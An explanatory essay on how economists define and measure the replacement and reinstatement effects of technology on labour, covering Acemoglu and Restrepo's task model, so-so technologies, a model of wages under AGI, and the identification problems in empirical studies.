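# The replacement and reinstatement effects of technology on labour, and how empirical studies test them

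## The two effects and how the literature defines them

A new machine or program can take over work that people did, which lowers the demand for labour. Economists call this the replacement effect or, in many papers, the displacement effect. Technology can also create new work in which people have the advantage over machines, which raises the demand for labour. This is the reinstatement effect. Alongside both effects, cheaper production increases sales, which leads to more hiring even where the work itself has not changed.

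*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) contains the best-known statement of the two effects. Other economists use the same terms with different meanings, so the same new hire can count as evidence of reinstatement in one study and of something else in another.

### Typists and databases

The United States had about 991,000 typists in 1984, according to *Occupational employment projections* (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, 1985), a forecast for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Offices were then replacing typewriters with word processors, which stored the text so that a typist could change a paragraph without retyping the page. By 2025 only 40,400 people worked as "word processors and typists", according to the Bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, which projects a fall to 26,500 by 2035. The occupational categories have changed over those forty years, so the counts are only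 roughly comparable, but employment clearly fell.

The same computers also created new work, such as writing programs, maintaining the machines and looking after the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Database Administrators and Architects* puts employment in that occupation at 144,500 in 2025. The duties it lists include designing databases, backing them up, keeping them secure and updating user permissions.

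Each of those duties is a task, a single piece of work needed for production, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Technology usually takes over tasks, while statistical agencies count jobs. A typist who also filed, proofread and answered the telephone could lose the retyping but keep the job. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, found a similar pattern in online adverts for office support jobs between 2007 and 2016. When firms adopted new office software, they asked applicants for more skill and added tasks from higher-skilled office work to the jobs.

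Technology can later reduce the number of workers needed for new work, as it did for typing. The Bureau expects no growth in the number of database administrators between 2025 and 2035, because cloud computing lets fewer of them serve more companies. It expects the number of database architects, who design the systems, to grow by 9 per cent.

### Gross and net change

Silvestri and Lukasiewicz expected word processing to shrink typists' share of employment in virtually every industry. They nevertheless expected the number of typists to rise in many industries, because the industries themselves would grow. Their forecast for 1995 came in three versions, with slow, moderate and fast growth, and all three used the same assumptions about the mix of occupations each industry would need. Under slow growth the country lost 29,000 typists. Under moderate growth it gained 11,000, and under fast growth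 47,000. The assumed effect of the word processor was identical each time. Anyone who looked only at the final number of typists would have concluded in one case that the technology destroyed typing jobs and in the other two that it did no harm. (In the event the technology moved faster than the forecasters thought. Employment of typists and word processors fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 1995, while employment of systems analysts nearly tripled.)

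Gross change means the jobs lost and the jobs gained, each counted separately. Net change is the gains minus the losses. The two can differ greatly, and the net figure can hide who loses out. Office and administrative support made up less than 12 per cent of US jobs in 1950, about 17 per cent in 1980 and roughly the 1950 share again by 2019, according to *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Dillender and Forsythe. They compared local labour markets and found that office software reduced employment in office support while total employment rose modestly. College-educated women took most of the gains, so the net rise hides a worse outcome for office clerks without degrees.

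Counting jobs has another drawback, which is that it treats all jobs as equal. The median file clerk earned $43,600 in 2025 and the median database architect $139,500. Economists therefore often measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. The wage bill is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{wage bill} = \text{value added} \times \text{labour share}$$

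Value added is the value of a firm's or industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys from others. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital.

An imaginary insurer has value added of $10 million and a labour share of 60 per cent, so its wage bill is $6 million. Software then takes over the typing and filing, and the labour share drops to 50 per cent. Because handling a policy now costs less, the insurer sells more policies and value added rises to $11 million. The wage bill falls to $5.5 million. If sales had grown enough to raise value added to $13 million, the wage bill would have risen to $6.5 million, even though software had taken over the same tasks. Suppose instead that value added stays at $11 million, but the insurer also sets up a customer database that needs people to run it. The labour share climbs back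 to 55 per cent, and the wage bill is $6.05 million. An economist who has only the wage bill for the two dates sees a rise of less than one per cent and could easily conclude that little had changed.

### Acemoglu and Restrepo: which tasks people perform

Acemoglu and Restrepo define both effects by how production tasks are divided between labour and capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, and the resulting fall in labour demand is the replacement effect. Technology can also add new tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage, meaning that using people costs less than using machines for the same output. The resulting rise in labour demand is the reinstatement effect.

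In their formal model, replacement always lowers the labour share and reinstatement always raises it, whatever happens to output. In the insurer's accounts, the fall from 60 to 50 per cent reflects replacement, and the recovery to 55 per cent reflects reinstatement.

The growth in value added from $10 million to $11 million is part of neither effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in labour demand the productivity effect. Automation lowers costs, so output expands, and the expansion raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still perform. If the insurer sells more policies and hires another claims investigator to do the same work as before, that hire is a productivity effect, because no task has moved between people and machines and no new task has been created.

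This definition is deliberately narrow. A technology that only makes people faster at a task they already perform does not change how tasks are divided between people and machines, so it causes neither replacement nor reinstatement.

### Hötte and colleagues: labour per unit of output, and jobs linked to the technology

Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Technology and jobs*, needed definitions for a different purpose. They were reviewing 127 empirical studies, most of which measured employment and few of which recorded tasks. They begin with a general production function:

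$$Q = A_Q\, f(A_L L,\; A_X X)$$

Here $Q$ is quality-adjusted output, $L$ is labour and $X$ is all other inputs. The $A$ terms describe the technology: $A_L$ measures how productive labour is, $A_X$ measures how productive the other inputs are, and $A_Q$ measures how much output a given set of inputs yields.

Replacement occurs when a technology lets a firm use less labour for a given quantity of output. In the pure case, $A_L$ rises and everything else except $L$ stays the same, so if $A_L$ doubles, the firm needs half the labour. This definition applies whether a machine has taken over a task or people have become quicker at it.

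Hötte and colleagues then add that a rise in $A_L$ replaces labour only if output does not expand enough to make up for it. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "for a given quantity of output". The measure of labour saved is gross if output is held fixed, which it never is in real data, and much closer to net if output can expand.

Hötte and colleagues define reinstatement as the creation of new jobs directly linked to the new technology, such as programming, maintenance and data management in the case of computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo would agree that these jobs count, but this definition also includes jobs at the equipment's suppliers, jobs in downstream industries that expand because their inputs have become cheaper, and extra demand for workers whose tasks machines cannot do but whom the technology makes more productive. Hötte and colleagues note that these mechanisms are hard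 to tell apart in data.

### One hire under two definitions

Suppose the insurer gives its financial analysts spreadsheets. Each analyst gets more work done in a day and is therefore worth more to the firm, so the firm hires another. The new analyst does the same tasks as the others.

Under Hötte and colleagues' definition, this hire is reinstatement, because the technology raised the productivity of a worker it could not replace and demand for such workers rose. Under Acemoglu and Restrepo's, it is a productivity effect, because the range of tasks has not changed. Hiring the insurer's first database administrator is reinstatement under both definitions, because that job's tasks did not exist before there was a database.

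Definitions of replacement also disagree on some cases. If the insurer buys better keyboards and needs fewer typing hours for the same letters, Hötte and colleagues would call the drop in hours replacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo would not, because people still do all the typing.

| What happens | Acemoglu and Restrepo | Hötte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A word processor takes over retyping, and the firm needs fewer typists | Replacement | Replacement |
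| Better keyboards let fewer typists produce the same letters | No replacement: people still perform the task | Replacement |
| The firm hires its first database administrator | Reinstatement | Reinstatement |
| Spreadsheets make analysts more productive, and the firm hires another for the same tasks | Productivity effect | Reinstatement |
| The computer maker sells more machines and hires another packer | Productivity effect | Reinstatement (a job at a supplier) |
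| Insurance gets cheaper, customers eat out more, and a restaurant hires a waiter | Productivity effect | Real income effect |

The choice of definition matters because the extra analyst and the database administrator each add one to employment, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model only the administrator's new tasks push the labour share back up. An economy could automate for decades and keep everybody employed through growing output while workers receive a shrinking share of what it produces. That economy might show plenty of reinstatement under the broader definition and none under the narrower one.

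The categories are hard to separate in Dillender and Forsythe's results on office software. Office support workers' pay rose relative to that of other workers, and Dillender and Forsythe argue from this that the software did more to make those workers productive than to take over their tasks. But employment in office support fell. Under Hötte and colleagues' definition, that fall can count as support for replacement. Under Acemoglu and Restrepo's, it matters how much of the fall came from software taking over tasks and how much from fewer people doing the same tasks more efficiently, which can't be determined from the employment figure alone.

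Both definitions are valid. Acemoglu and Restrepo's is more precise but harder to measure, since few datasets record who or what performs a task. Hötte and colleagues' definition fits the data that most studies have, but it does not separate new kinds of work from more of the old kinds.

### The productivity effect and the real income effect

Hötte and colleagues divide Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect in two. They count the part close to the technology, such as the extra analyst or the packer at the computer maker, as reinstatement. They call the part that works through people's spending the real income effect.

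It runs through several steps. A technology lowers a firm's costs, and the firm passes at least some of the saving on in lower prices. It may also raise wages for some workers and returns for the owners of capital. Hötte and colleagues write real income as

$$I = \frac{wL + rK}{P}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ the return on capital $K$, and $P$ the price level. Lower prices or higher earnings raise $I$. People then buy more, firms produce more, and to do so they hire. The jobs may be nowhere near the technology: the waiter in the table owes the job to insurance software and has no way of knowing it.

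Any of the steps can fail. A firm with little competition can keep the saving as profit. If most of the gain goes to people who spend little of any extra income, demand barely rises. Demand for the product may also respond only weakly to its price, as is probably the case for household insurance, since few people would buy a second policy because the price fell.

The distinction between reinstatement and the real income effect is also not always clear. One of Hötte and colleagues' examples of reinstatement is a firm that finds new customers because the technology made its products more affordable. But lower prices that attract more buyers are also the first step of the real income effect, so a reviewer could count the resulting jobs under either heading.

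The question began with the idea that cheaper goods will make up for lost work, which is much older than the word "reinstatement". The English economist David Ricardo at first held that machinery would not change the demand for labour and that workers, like everyone else, would gain from cheaper commodities. In 1821, a few years after textile workers known as Luddites had smashed machines for fear of losing their trades, Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The encyclopedia entry *Machinery Question, The* describes the chapter as a recantation. Ricardo now thought machinery "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers", and explained that the earlier mistake was to suppose that whenever a society's net income (roughly, profits and rents) grew, its gross income, which also has to support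 the workers, would grow too. But in 1830 Nassau Senior argued in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* that machinery could lower the general rate of wages in only two exceptional cases. Karl Marx later attacked what Ramirez (2019) calls the "compensation principle", the claim that machinery which throws people out of work also frees enough capital to employ them again.

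## The task model: when technology lowers or raises demand for labour

Automation takes over some of people's work but also makes production cheaper. Its net effect on the wage bill depends on how much it lowers the labour share and how much it raises value added. Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model that derives both from the tasks that people and machines perform, which can be used to work out when the wage bill rises or falls.

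### Tasks on a line

The model orders all the tasks in production along a line by how good people are at them compared with machines. Each task has a position $z$ between $N-1$ and $N$, so the line always has a length of one. At an insurer, copying letters might sit near the left end and investigating suspicious claims near the right.

Capital performs every task up to a point $I$ on the line, and labour performs every task beyond it. Automation moves $I$ to the right. Inventing a new task moves $N$ to the right, and the oldest task drops off the left end because the line's length is fixed. When the insurer sets up a customer database, maintaining the database is added at the right end and keeping the card index drops off the left.

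The amount of each task that gets done is

$$Y(z)=\begin{cases}A_K\,\gamma_K(z)\,k(z) & \text{if } z\le I\\[2pt] A_L\,\gamma_L(z)\,l(z) & \text{if } z> I\end{cases}$$

Here $k(z)$ and $l(z)$ are the capital and labour that firms use in task $z$. $A_K$ and $A_L$ measure how productive capital and labour are in general, while $\gamma_K(z)$ and $\gamma_L(z)$ measure how productive they are in task $z$. The tasks run from left to right in increasing order of $\gamma_L(z)/\gamma_K(z)$. People could still do the tasks to the left of $I$, but Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines do them more cheaply, so firms automate as soon as the technology allows.

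Total output $Y$ combines all the tasks:

$$Y=\left(\int_{N-1}^{N}Y(z)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,dz\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, measures how readily firms use less of one task and more of another when relative costs change. If $\sigma$ equals 1, each task keeps the same share of total cost regardless of prices. If $\sigma$ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, and a task that becomes more expensive takes up a larger share of total cost.

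Once firms have spread their workers and machines efficiently over the tasks, output depends only on the total amounts of labour $L$ and capital $K$:

$$Y=\Pi(I,N)\left[\Gamma(I,N)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\big(1-\Gamma(I,N)\big)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(A_K K)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$\Pi(I,N)$ captures how productive the whole set of tasks is. $\Gamma(I,N)$ is the labour task content of production, the share of tasks that labour performs, adjusted for productivity:

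$$\Gamma(I,N)=\frac{\int_{I}^{N}\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}dz}{\int_{N-1}^{I}\gamma_K(z)^{\sigma-1}dz+\int_{I}^{N}\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}dz}$$

The integral in the numerator adds up labour's tasks, and the denominator adds capital's tasks to them. With a wage of $w$ and a rental price of capital of $r$, the labour share is

$$s_L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\Gamma(I,N)}{\Gamma(I,N)}\left(\dfrac{r/A_K}{w/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

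The large bracket compares the costs of capital and labour, adjusted for their general productivity. The labour share can therefore change when either these relative costs or $\Gamma$ changes, but only a change in $\Gamma$ is replacement or reinstatement.

### Why the direction does not depend on the elasticity

When $I$ rises, the labour integral gets shorter and the capital integral gets longer. The terms inside both integrals are positive for any $\sigma$, so $\Gamma$ falls. This raises $(1-\Gamma)/\Gamma$, which lowers the labour share. When $N$ rises, labour gains a task at the right end and capital loses one at the left end, so $\Gamma$ and the labour share both rise.

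Wages also respond to automation, and it might seem that a large enough fall in wages could bring the work back. If $\sigma$ is above 1, cheaper labour does lead firms to use more of the tasks that people perform. But with fixed amounts of labour and capital, the ratio of labour's share to capital's share works out as

$$\frac{s_L}{1-s_L}=\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1-\Gamma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{A_L L}{A_K K}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

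The exponent $1/\sigma$ is always positive. The fall in wages can soften the drop in the labour share but cannot reverse it.

Automation can still raise or lower the wage bill, as in the insurer example. A new task always raises the wage bill, because it increases both output and the labour share.

### A worked example

The formula is simplest when $\sigma$ equals 1. Every $\gamma$ is then raised to the power of zero, so each of these terms equals one. Relative costs also drop out, and the labour share equals the length of labour's part of the line, $N-I$.

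In an industry with value added of $100 million, $N=1$ and $I=0.40$, the labour share is 60 per cent and the wage bill is $60 million. If new software automates another 5 per cent of the tasks, $I$ rises to 0.45 and the labour share drops to 55 per cent. Value added must then grow by 9.1 per cent ($0.60/0.55 \approx 1.091$) to keep the wage bill at $60 million. If value added grows by only 5 per cent, to $105 million, the wage bill falls by 3.75 per cent, to $57.75 million.

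Now suppose new tasks appear and $N$ rises to 1.05. The line then runs from 0.05 to 1.05, people perform the tasks from 0.45 to 1.05, and the labour share returns to 60 per cent. Even if the new tasks add nothing to output, the wage bill becomes $63 million.

### So-so technologies

Whether value added grows by 5 per cent or by 9.1 per cent depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. With $\sigma$ equal to 1 and fixed amounts of labour and capital, the growth in output from automating a small set of tasks is

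$$\Delta\ln Y=\Delta I\times\ln\left(\frac{w/(A_L\gamma_L)}{r/(A_K\gamma_K)}\right)$$

where $\Delta I$ is the share of tasks that firms automate, and the bracket is the cost of doing those tasks with labour divided by the cost of doing them with capital. Applied to the industry above, where $I$ rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the formula gives these results:

| Average cost of the machine, compared with labour, in the automated tasks | Growth in value added | Change in the wage bill |
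|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | −7.8% |
| 38% | 5% | −3.75% |
| 17.5% | 9.1% | none |
| 10% | 12.2% | +2.9% |

All four machines take over the same tasks and cut the labour share by the same five points. The machine that saves its owner 10 per cent lowers the wage bill the most, while the one that saves 90 per cent raises it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but saves them little. On this account, so-so technologies are the worst kind of automation for workers, contrary to the common fear that more capable machines do more harm to labour.

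So-so technologies are possible because people and machines can be close substitutes within a single task. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) point out in *Tasks At Work* that even a small cost advantage can then move the whole task from one to the other. Many workers can therefore lose work while productivity barely changes.

The table leaves out new investment. If automation makes capital more profitable and firms respond by buying more of it, output grows further and the wage bill is higher than the table shows.

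### Making people or machines better at their existing tasks

Before the task models, economists usually described technology as making labour or capital more productive in general, represented here by a rise in $A_L$ or $A_K$. These changes do not affect $I$, $N$ or $\Gamma$. Suppose $A_L$ rises by 10 per cent in the example. With $\sigma$ equal to 1, output and the wage bill both grow by 5.9 per cent, and the labour share stays at 60 per cent. With $\sigma$ at 0.8, the labour share falls to 59.4 per cent and the wage bill grows by nearly 5 per cent. With $\sigma$ above 1, the labour share rises, but the change is again small.

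In practice, improvements are usually narrower than a rise in $A_L$. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which improves its user's work only at drilling. They expect such tools to raise productivity, with little effect on wages and inequality. Improving machines at tasks they already perform, such as by speeding up software a firm already runs, raises output and always pushes real wages up, because no worker loses a task to the machines. The effect on the labour share is small and can be positive or negative.

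Some economists call any technology that helps workers "augmenting". Acemoglu and colleagues object because this groups a better drill with technologies that create new work, and only new work raises the labour share substantially.

They also compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and race, between 1980 and 2016. Automation and new tasks together explained 67 to 84 per cent of the differences in wage growth between groups. General improvements in the productivity of skilled or unskilled labour explained no more than a few percentage points. These results support the distinction between changing tasks and improving performance at old ones. The comparison cannot show whether workers as a whole gained, because it leaves out any productivity gain that raised everybody's pay.

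### Shifts between sectors

The example so far has had one industry, but an economy has many, with different labour shares. The national labour share is the average of these, weighted by value added, so it can change when activity moves from one industry to another, even if no task in either industry moves between labour and capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the composition effect.

Suppose an economy consists of insurance, with a labour share of 60 per cent, and electricity, with 30 per cent. Each produces half of value added, so the national labour share is 45 per cent. Better turbines then make electricity cheaper. Households use only slightly more of it and spend the savings on insurance, which grows to 60 per cent of value added. The national labour share rises to 48 per cent, although insurers and power stations divide their tasks between people and machines as before. Anyone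 looking only at the national figure could mistake the rise for reinstatement.

The shift can also go the other way. If cheap electricity led households to buy so much more of it that the industry grew to 60 per cent of value added, the national labour share would fall to 42 per cent. The outcome depends on how demand for each product responds to prices and incomes, which cannot be inferred from the task content of the two industries.

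Automation in one sector can create demand for labour in another through the same channel. But Acemoglu and colleagues expect automation to act mainly by moving tasks from labour to capital, and imports of finished goods to act mainly by shifting activity between sectors.

### Does automation lead to new tasks?

Nothing in the model so far makes $N$ keep up with $I$. If automation takes over 2 per cent of tasks a year and new tasks add 1 per cent, the labour share in the example falls from 60 to 50 per cent in ten years. The share stays constant only if $N$ and $I$ move at the same speed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

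Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between man and machine*, explain why new tasks might catch up with automation. Inventors and firms seek profit, and they can direct their research towards either automating existing tasks or creating new ones. Automation lowers the cost of labour relative to what labour produces. A machine that replaces people then saves its buyer less, while a new product or service that needs people becomes cheaper to provide. Research therefore shifts towards new tasks, $N$ starts to catch up, and the labour share recovers.

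The worked example illustrates the size of this incentive. If the amounts of labour and capital stay the same, the rise in $I$ from 0.40 to 0.45 lowers the wage by 18.5 per cent relative to the rental price of capital. An automation project that would have saved 10 per cent of a task's cost before this change would now lose money.

The argument requires people to have a comparative advantage in new tasks when these appear, because otherwise cheap labour would give inventors no reason to create them. It must also be possible to invent new tasks at a reasonable cost. If automating old tasks is much easier than inventing new ones, researchers will favour automation until labour has become very cheap, and the labour share will settle at a low level. Capital must not become too cheap either. In the 2018 model, firms eventually automate every task if the long-run rental price of capital is low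 enough compared with the wage.

Wages also have to reflect what workers could earn elsewhere. If bargaining or regulation keeps pay above that level, an employer saves the full wage by automating, but the economy saves only what the displaced worker could produce in another job. Firms then have a reason to automate more than is efficient, and labour costs fall less, which makes new tasks less attractive.

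Acemoglu and Restrepo call the incentive "powerful" but say there is no guarantee it is powerful enough. Their later measurements for the United States show replacement speeding up and reinstatement slowing down over about three decades, which is hard to reconcile with a quick correction. The correction could still be happening slowly, or it could keep falling behind because capital keeps getting cheaper.

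In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which simulates an economy that automates heavily with AI, the labour share eventually settles near 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and near 60 per cent if new tasks fully balance automation. How strongly new tasks respond to automation is an input to the simulation, so the results show how much that response matters but not which case is likelier. More reinstatement also slightly lowers long-run output in the simulation, because income moves from owners of capital to households that save less, which leaves less money for investment.

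### If machines can do the new tasks too

The 2018 argument depends on people being better than machines at new tasks, at least for a while. If capital performed a new task from the start, $N$ would rise without creating work for labour. In the example, new tasks of this kind would leave the labour share at 55 per cent, and further automation of old tasks would then lower it, with nothing to offset the fall.

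Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes this possibility to its limit with a model of an economy that has artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo (who has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute, meaning computing resources. The amount of any type of work $\omega$ that gets done is

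$$X(\omega)=L(\omega)+\frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L(\omega)$ is human labour, $Q(\omega)$ is compute, and $\alpha(\omega)$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Work that only people can do has an infinite $\alpha$. Restrepo assumes that every $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite and that total compute $Q$ grows without limit. Jobs that depend on a human touch, such as therapy, have a high $\alpha$ but not an infinite one, on the reasoning that enough compute could make up for what the machine lacks.

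The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, also grows or becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so if only people did a type of bottleneck work, its price would rise until it was worth using compute instead. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

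If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

$$Y=A\left(Q+\sum_{s}\text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

Labour has become another source of compute, and its wage is $A\times\text{CEU}(s)$. Here $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute yields, and $\text{CEU}(s)$, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one person with skill $s$ in the most computationally demanding task that the person can do. Suppose the compute needed to replace an accountant costs $90 an hour. No firm would pay the accountant more, because it could rent the compute instead. If accountants earned less, hiring one would free compute worth $90 an hour for other uses, and competition between firms would push the wage up to $90. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than $A\times\text{CEU}(s)$, since otherwise firms would automate it.

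The cap stops growing once $A$ reaches its long-run level, but output keeps growing with $Q$, so the labour share tends to zero. On Restrepo's figures, this would take a large expansion of computing. A 2023 estimate put the capacity of the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$. Compute would have to double between 13 and 23 times from its 2023 level to equal the total for eight billion people. At that point workers could still receive up to half of all income. Restrepo cites an estimate of $10^{54}$ operations a second as a possible long-run level, at which labour's share would be negligible.

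Comparative advantage does not prevent this. People in the model still have jobs, specialising in the work where they save the most compute, but their labour is no longer scarce in the way that made the economy's growth depend on it.

New tasks could keep the labour share from vanishing only if inventors kept finding tasks that need ever more compute to automate, with the requirement growing as fast as compute itself. Restrepo's list of possible work is finite, and a newly invented task would be one more entry with its own finite $\alpha$. If that task were unusually hard for computers, it would raise the wages of those who could do it, but only once. The model has no inventors choosing between automation and new tasks, so it does not test whether cheap labour would lead them to invent such tasks. The 2018 argument therefore holds only if human advantages can be renewed indefinitely, which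 Restrepo's premises rule out.

### What workers would gain or lose

A falling labour share need not mean falling pay. Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy without AGI. Suppose that 1 per cent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way. Together they would produce output worth 1 per cent of the old wage bill. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But the model assumes that competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so they must earn at least that much. The proof covers total wages, not each worker's pay. It also weakens if production needs scarce land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

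Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question this comparison in *Discussion*, a reply published with the chapter. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's economy has already automated some tasks. It is much less clear whether workers would gain by going from partial to full automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

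Restrepo's own account of the transition partly supports them. If compute is the scarce resource, firms automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If compute is plentiful and the speed of automation depends on progress in algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible. Workers whose tasks computers cannot yet do may earn a large premium for a time. Once the last of those tasks becomes automatable, their wage drops abruptly to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

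Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can replace all work. They note that people watch sport partly because the athletes are human, so a faster machine would not provide the same thing. They concede that the economy could still grow without human labour, as long as sport is not a bottleneck. How much such work matters for the labour share depends on demand. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment, and Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale leaves out this shift. If people spent a steady share of their growing incomes on work that only humans could provide, that share would go to labour however much compute there was.

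*Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, attacks the assumption of substitution more directly. The title alludes to a comparison the economist Wassily Leontief made in the early 1980s between workers and the horses that tractors had replaced. The article concedes that if AI were a perfect substitute for labour, any cost advantage would eventually lead firms to use AI alone, but objects that the word "perfect" obscures large differences between tasks, industries and workers. This criticism fits the horse analogy better than it fits Restrepo's model, in which tasks differ greatly in how much compute they need. The model's key assumption is that machines will eventually be able to do every task, yet people in it keep working because compute remains scarce and wages adjust.

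Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues note that annual improvement in the performance of general-purpose microprocessors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. They also cite a 2024 estimate that, for many tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If that holds more widely, new tasks could keep supporting wages for decades after it became technically possible to automate them.

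## What a study must observe to tell the two effects apart

In the worked example, automation lowered an industry's labour share from 60 to 55 per cent and new tasks brought it back to 60. If both changes happen between two visits from the statistical office, the office records 60 per cent each time, as it would if neither had happened.

With $\sigma$ equal to 1, the labour share is $N-I$, so its change is

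$$\Delta s_L=\Delta N-\Delta I$$

The equation has one observed number on the left and two unknowns on the right, which economists call an identification problem. If the labour share does not change, that fits $\Delta N=\Delta I=0.05$, no change in either, or a rise of 0.20 in both. In the last case people have lost a third of the tasks they used to do. Measuring the labour share more accurately does not help, because even an exact zero fits all three pairs.

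The two effects may have nearly offset each other in the United States between 1947 and 1987. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that replacement lowered labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year over that period, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent. They needed an extra assumption to derive both estimates from a single figure.

### Cheaper output as a third unknown

Many studies observe pay or employment rather than the labour share, and the productivity effect also changes pay and employment. The table shows four possible outcomes for the example industry, which starts with value added of $100 million and a wage bill of $60 million. In all four, the wage bill rises to $63 million.

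| What happens | Tasks automated | New tasks | Labour share | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machines improve | none | none | 60% | $105m |
| Only new tasks appear | none | 3% | 63% | $100m |
| Automation and new tasks offset each other | 5% | 5% | 60% | $105m |
| Only automation, with a large fall in costs | 5% | none | 55% | $114.5m |

A researcher who sees only the wage bill cannot tell any of these industries apart. Adding the labour share helps identify the industry that only automated and the one that only gained new tasks. It does not distinguish the other two, which have the same labour share and value added even though tasks changed in only one of them.

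The two effects are slightly harder to tell apart when a study counts jobs instead of measuring the wage bill. A wage bill that is 5 per cent higher could mean 5 per cent more workers, or the same workers on 5 per cent more pay. The split depends on how readily people supply extra labour and how well the labour market works, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework does not model either.

To separate the effects, a researcher would want a record of which tasks people do and which machines do, and cases where automation varies independently of new tasks. The data would also have to cover the places, firms and industries where new jobs appear, over a period long enough to capture slow job creation, and each of these requirements is hard to meet.

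### A record of tasks

With a full list of tasks and who or what performed them, a researcher could count the changes in $I$ and $N$. But censuses ask people for their job and industry, not their tasks. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) reported "almost no direct, consistent measurement" of new tasks or of the forces that produce them. It instead tracked new tasks through new job titles in an index that the US Census Bureau keeps for its coders. The Bureau does not systematically delete obsolete titles, so the index cannot measure replacement.

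Researchers therefore tend to measure the two effects with different proxies. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers. To measure replacement, they took the part of each industry's fall in labour share that they could predict from robots, specialised machinery and software, and assigned it to groups according to how much of the industry's routine work each group did. To measure reinstatement through new tasks, they used the share of new job titles in the occupations where each group worked, assuming that every new title represents the same amount of new work.

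By these measures, American workers on average lost 19 per cent of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 and gained 22 per cent from new tasks. The net gain of three points is far smaller than either gross change, so a modest error in either proxy would turn it into a loss.

### Automation that varies independently of new tasks

To tell the two effects apart, a study needs a measure of each and cases where they don't move together. They may move together because a single invention can both replace labour and create new work for it. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They call a patent an automation innovation if it resembles the tasks an occupation performs, and an augmentation innovation if it resembles what the occupation produces. One patent, "System and method for securing data", counts as augmentation for computer scientists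 and as automation for office machine operators.

Demand also links the two. When people want more of what an occupation produces, it becomes more profitable to invent machines for the work and to develop new specialities within it, so a growing occupation attracts both. Autor and colleagues found that occupations' exposure to the two kinds of patent had a correlation of 0.63 in 1940–1980 and 0.74 in 1980–2018, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of this may come from their method, which they acknowledge may not separate the two kinds cleanly. Wages are another link. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, automation makes labour cheaper, which encourages the invention of new tasks.

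Suppose each point of automation lowers an occupation's pay by 1 per cent and each point of new tasks raises it by 1 per cent. If occupations with 10 more points of automation also tend to have 7 more points of new tasks, their pay falls by only 3 per cent relative to other occupations. A researcher who measured only automation would conclude that it lowers pay only slightly.

The error can also go the other way. Across Acemoglu and colleagues' worker groups, task losses and new tasks are negatively correlated, as people without degrees lost more tasks and gained fewer new ones. Each measure, used alone, therefore picks up part of the other's effect. When the regression included only automation, a group that lost 10 more points of its tasks had 16.5 per cent lower relative wage growth. Adding new tasks to the regression reduced this to 11.9 per cent. The estimate for 10 points of new tasks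 fell from 23.2 per cent when used alone to 8.5 per cent when both measures were included.

A study can estimate the two effects separately only because some occupations are more exposed to automation than to augmentation, or the reverse. Between 1980 and 2018, for instance, machinists were much more exposed to automation, and industrial engineers to augmentation. The closer the correlation between the two exposures is to 1, the fewer such occupations there are, and the more the result depends on them.

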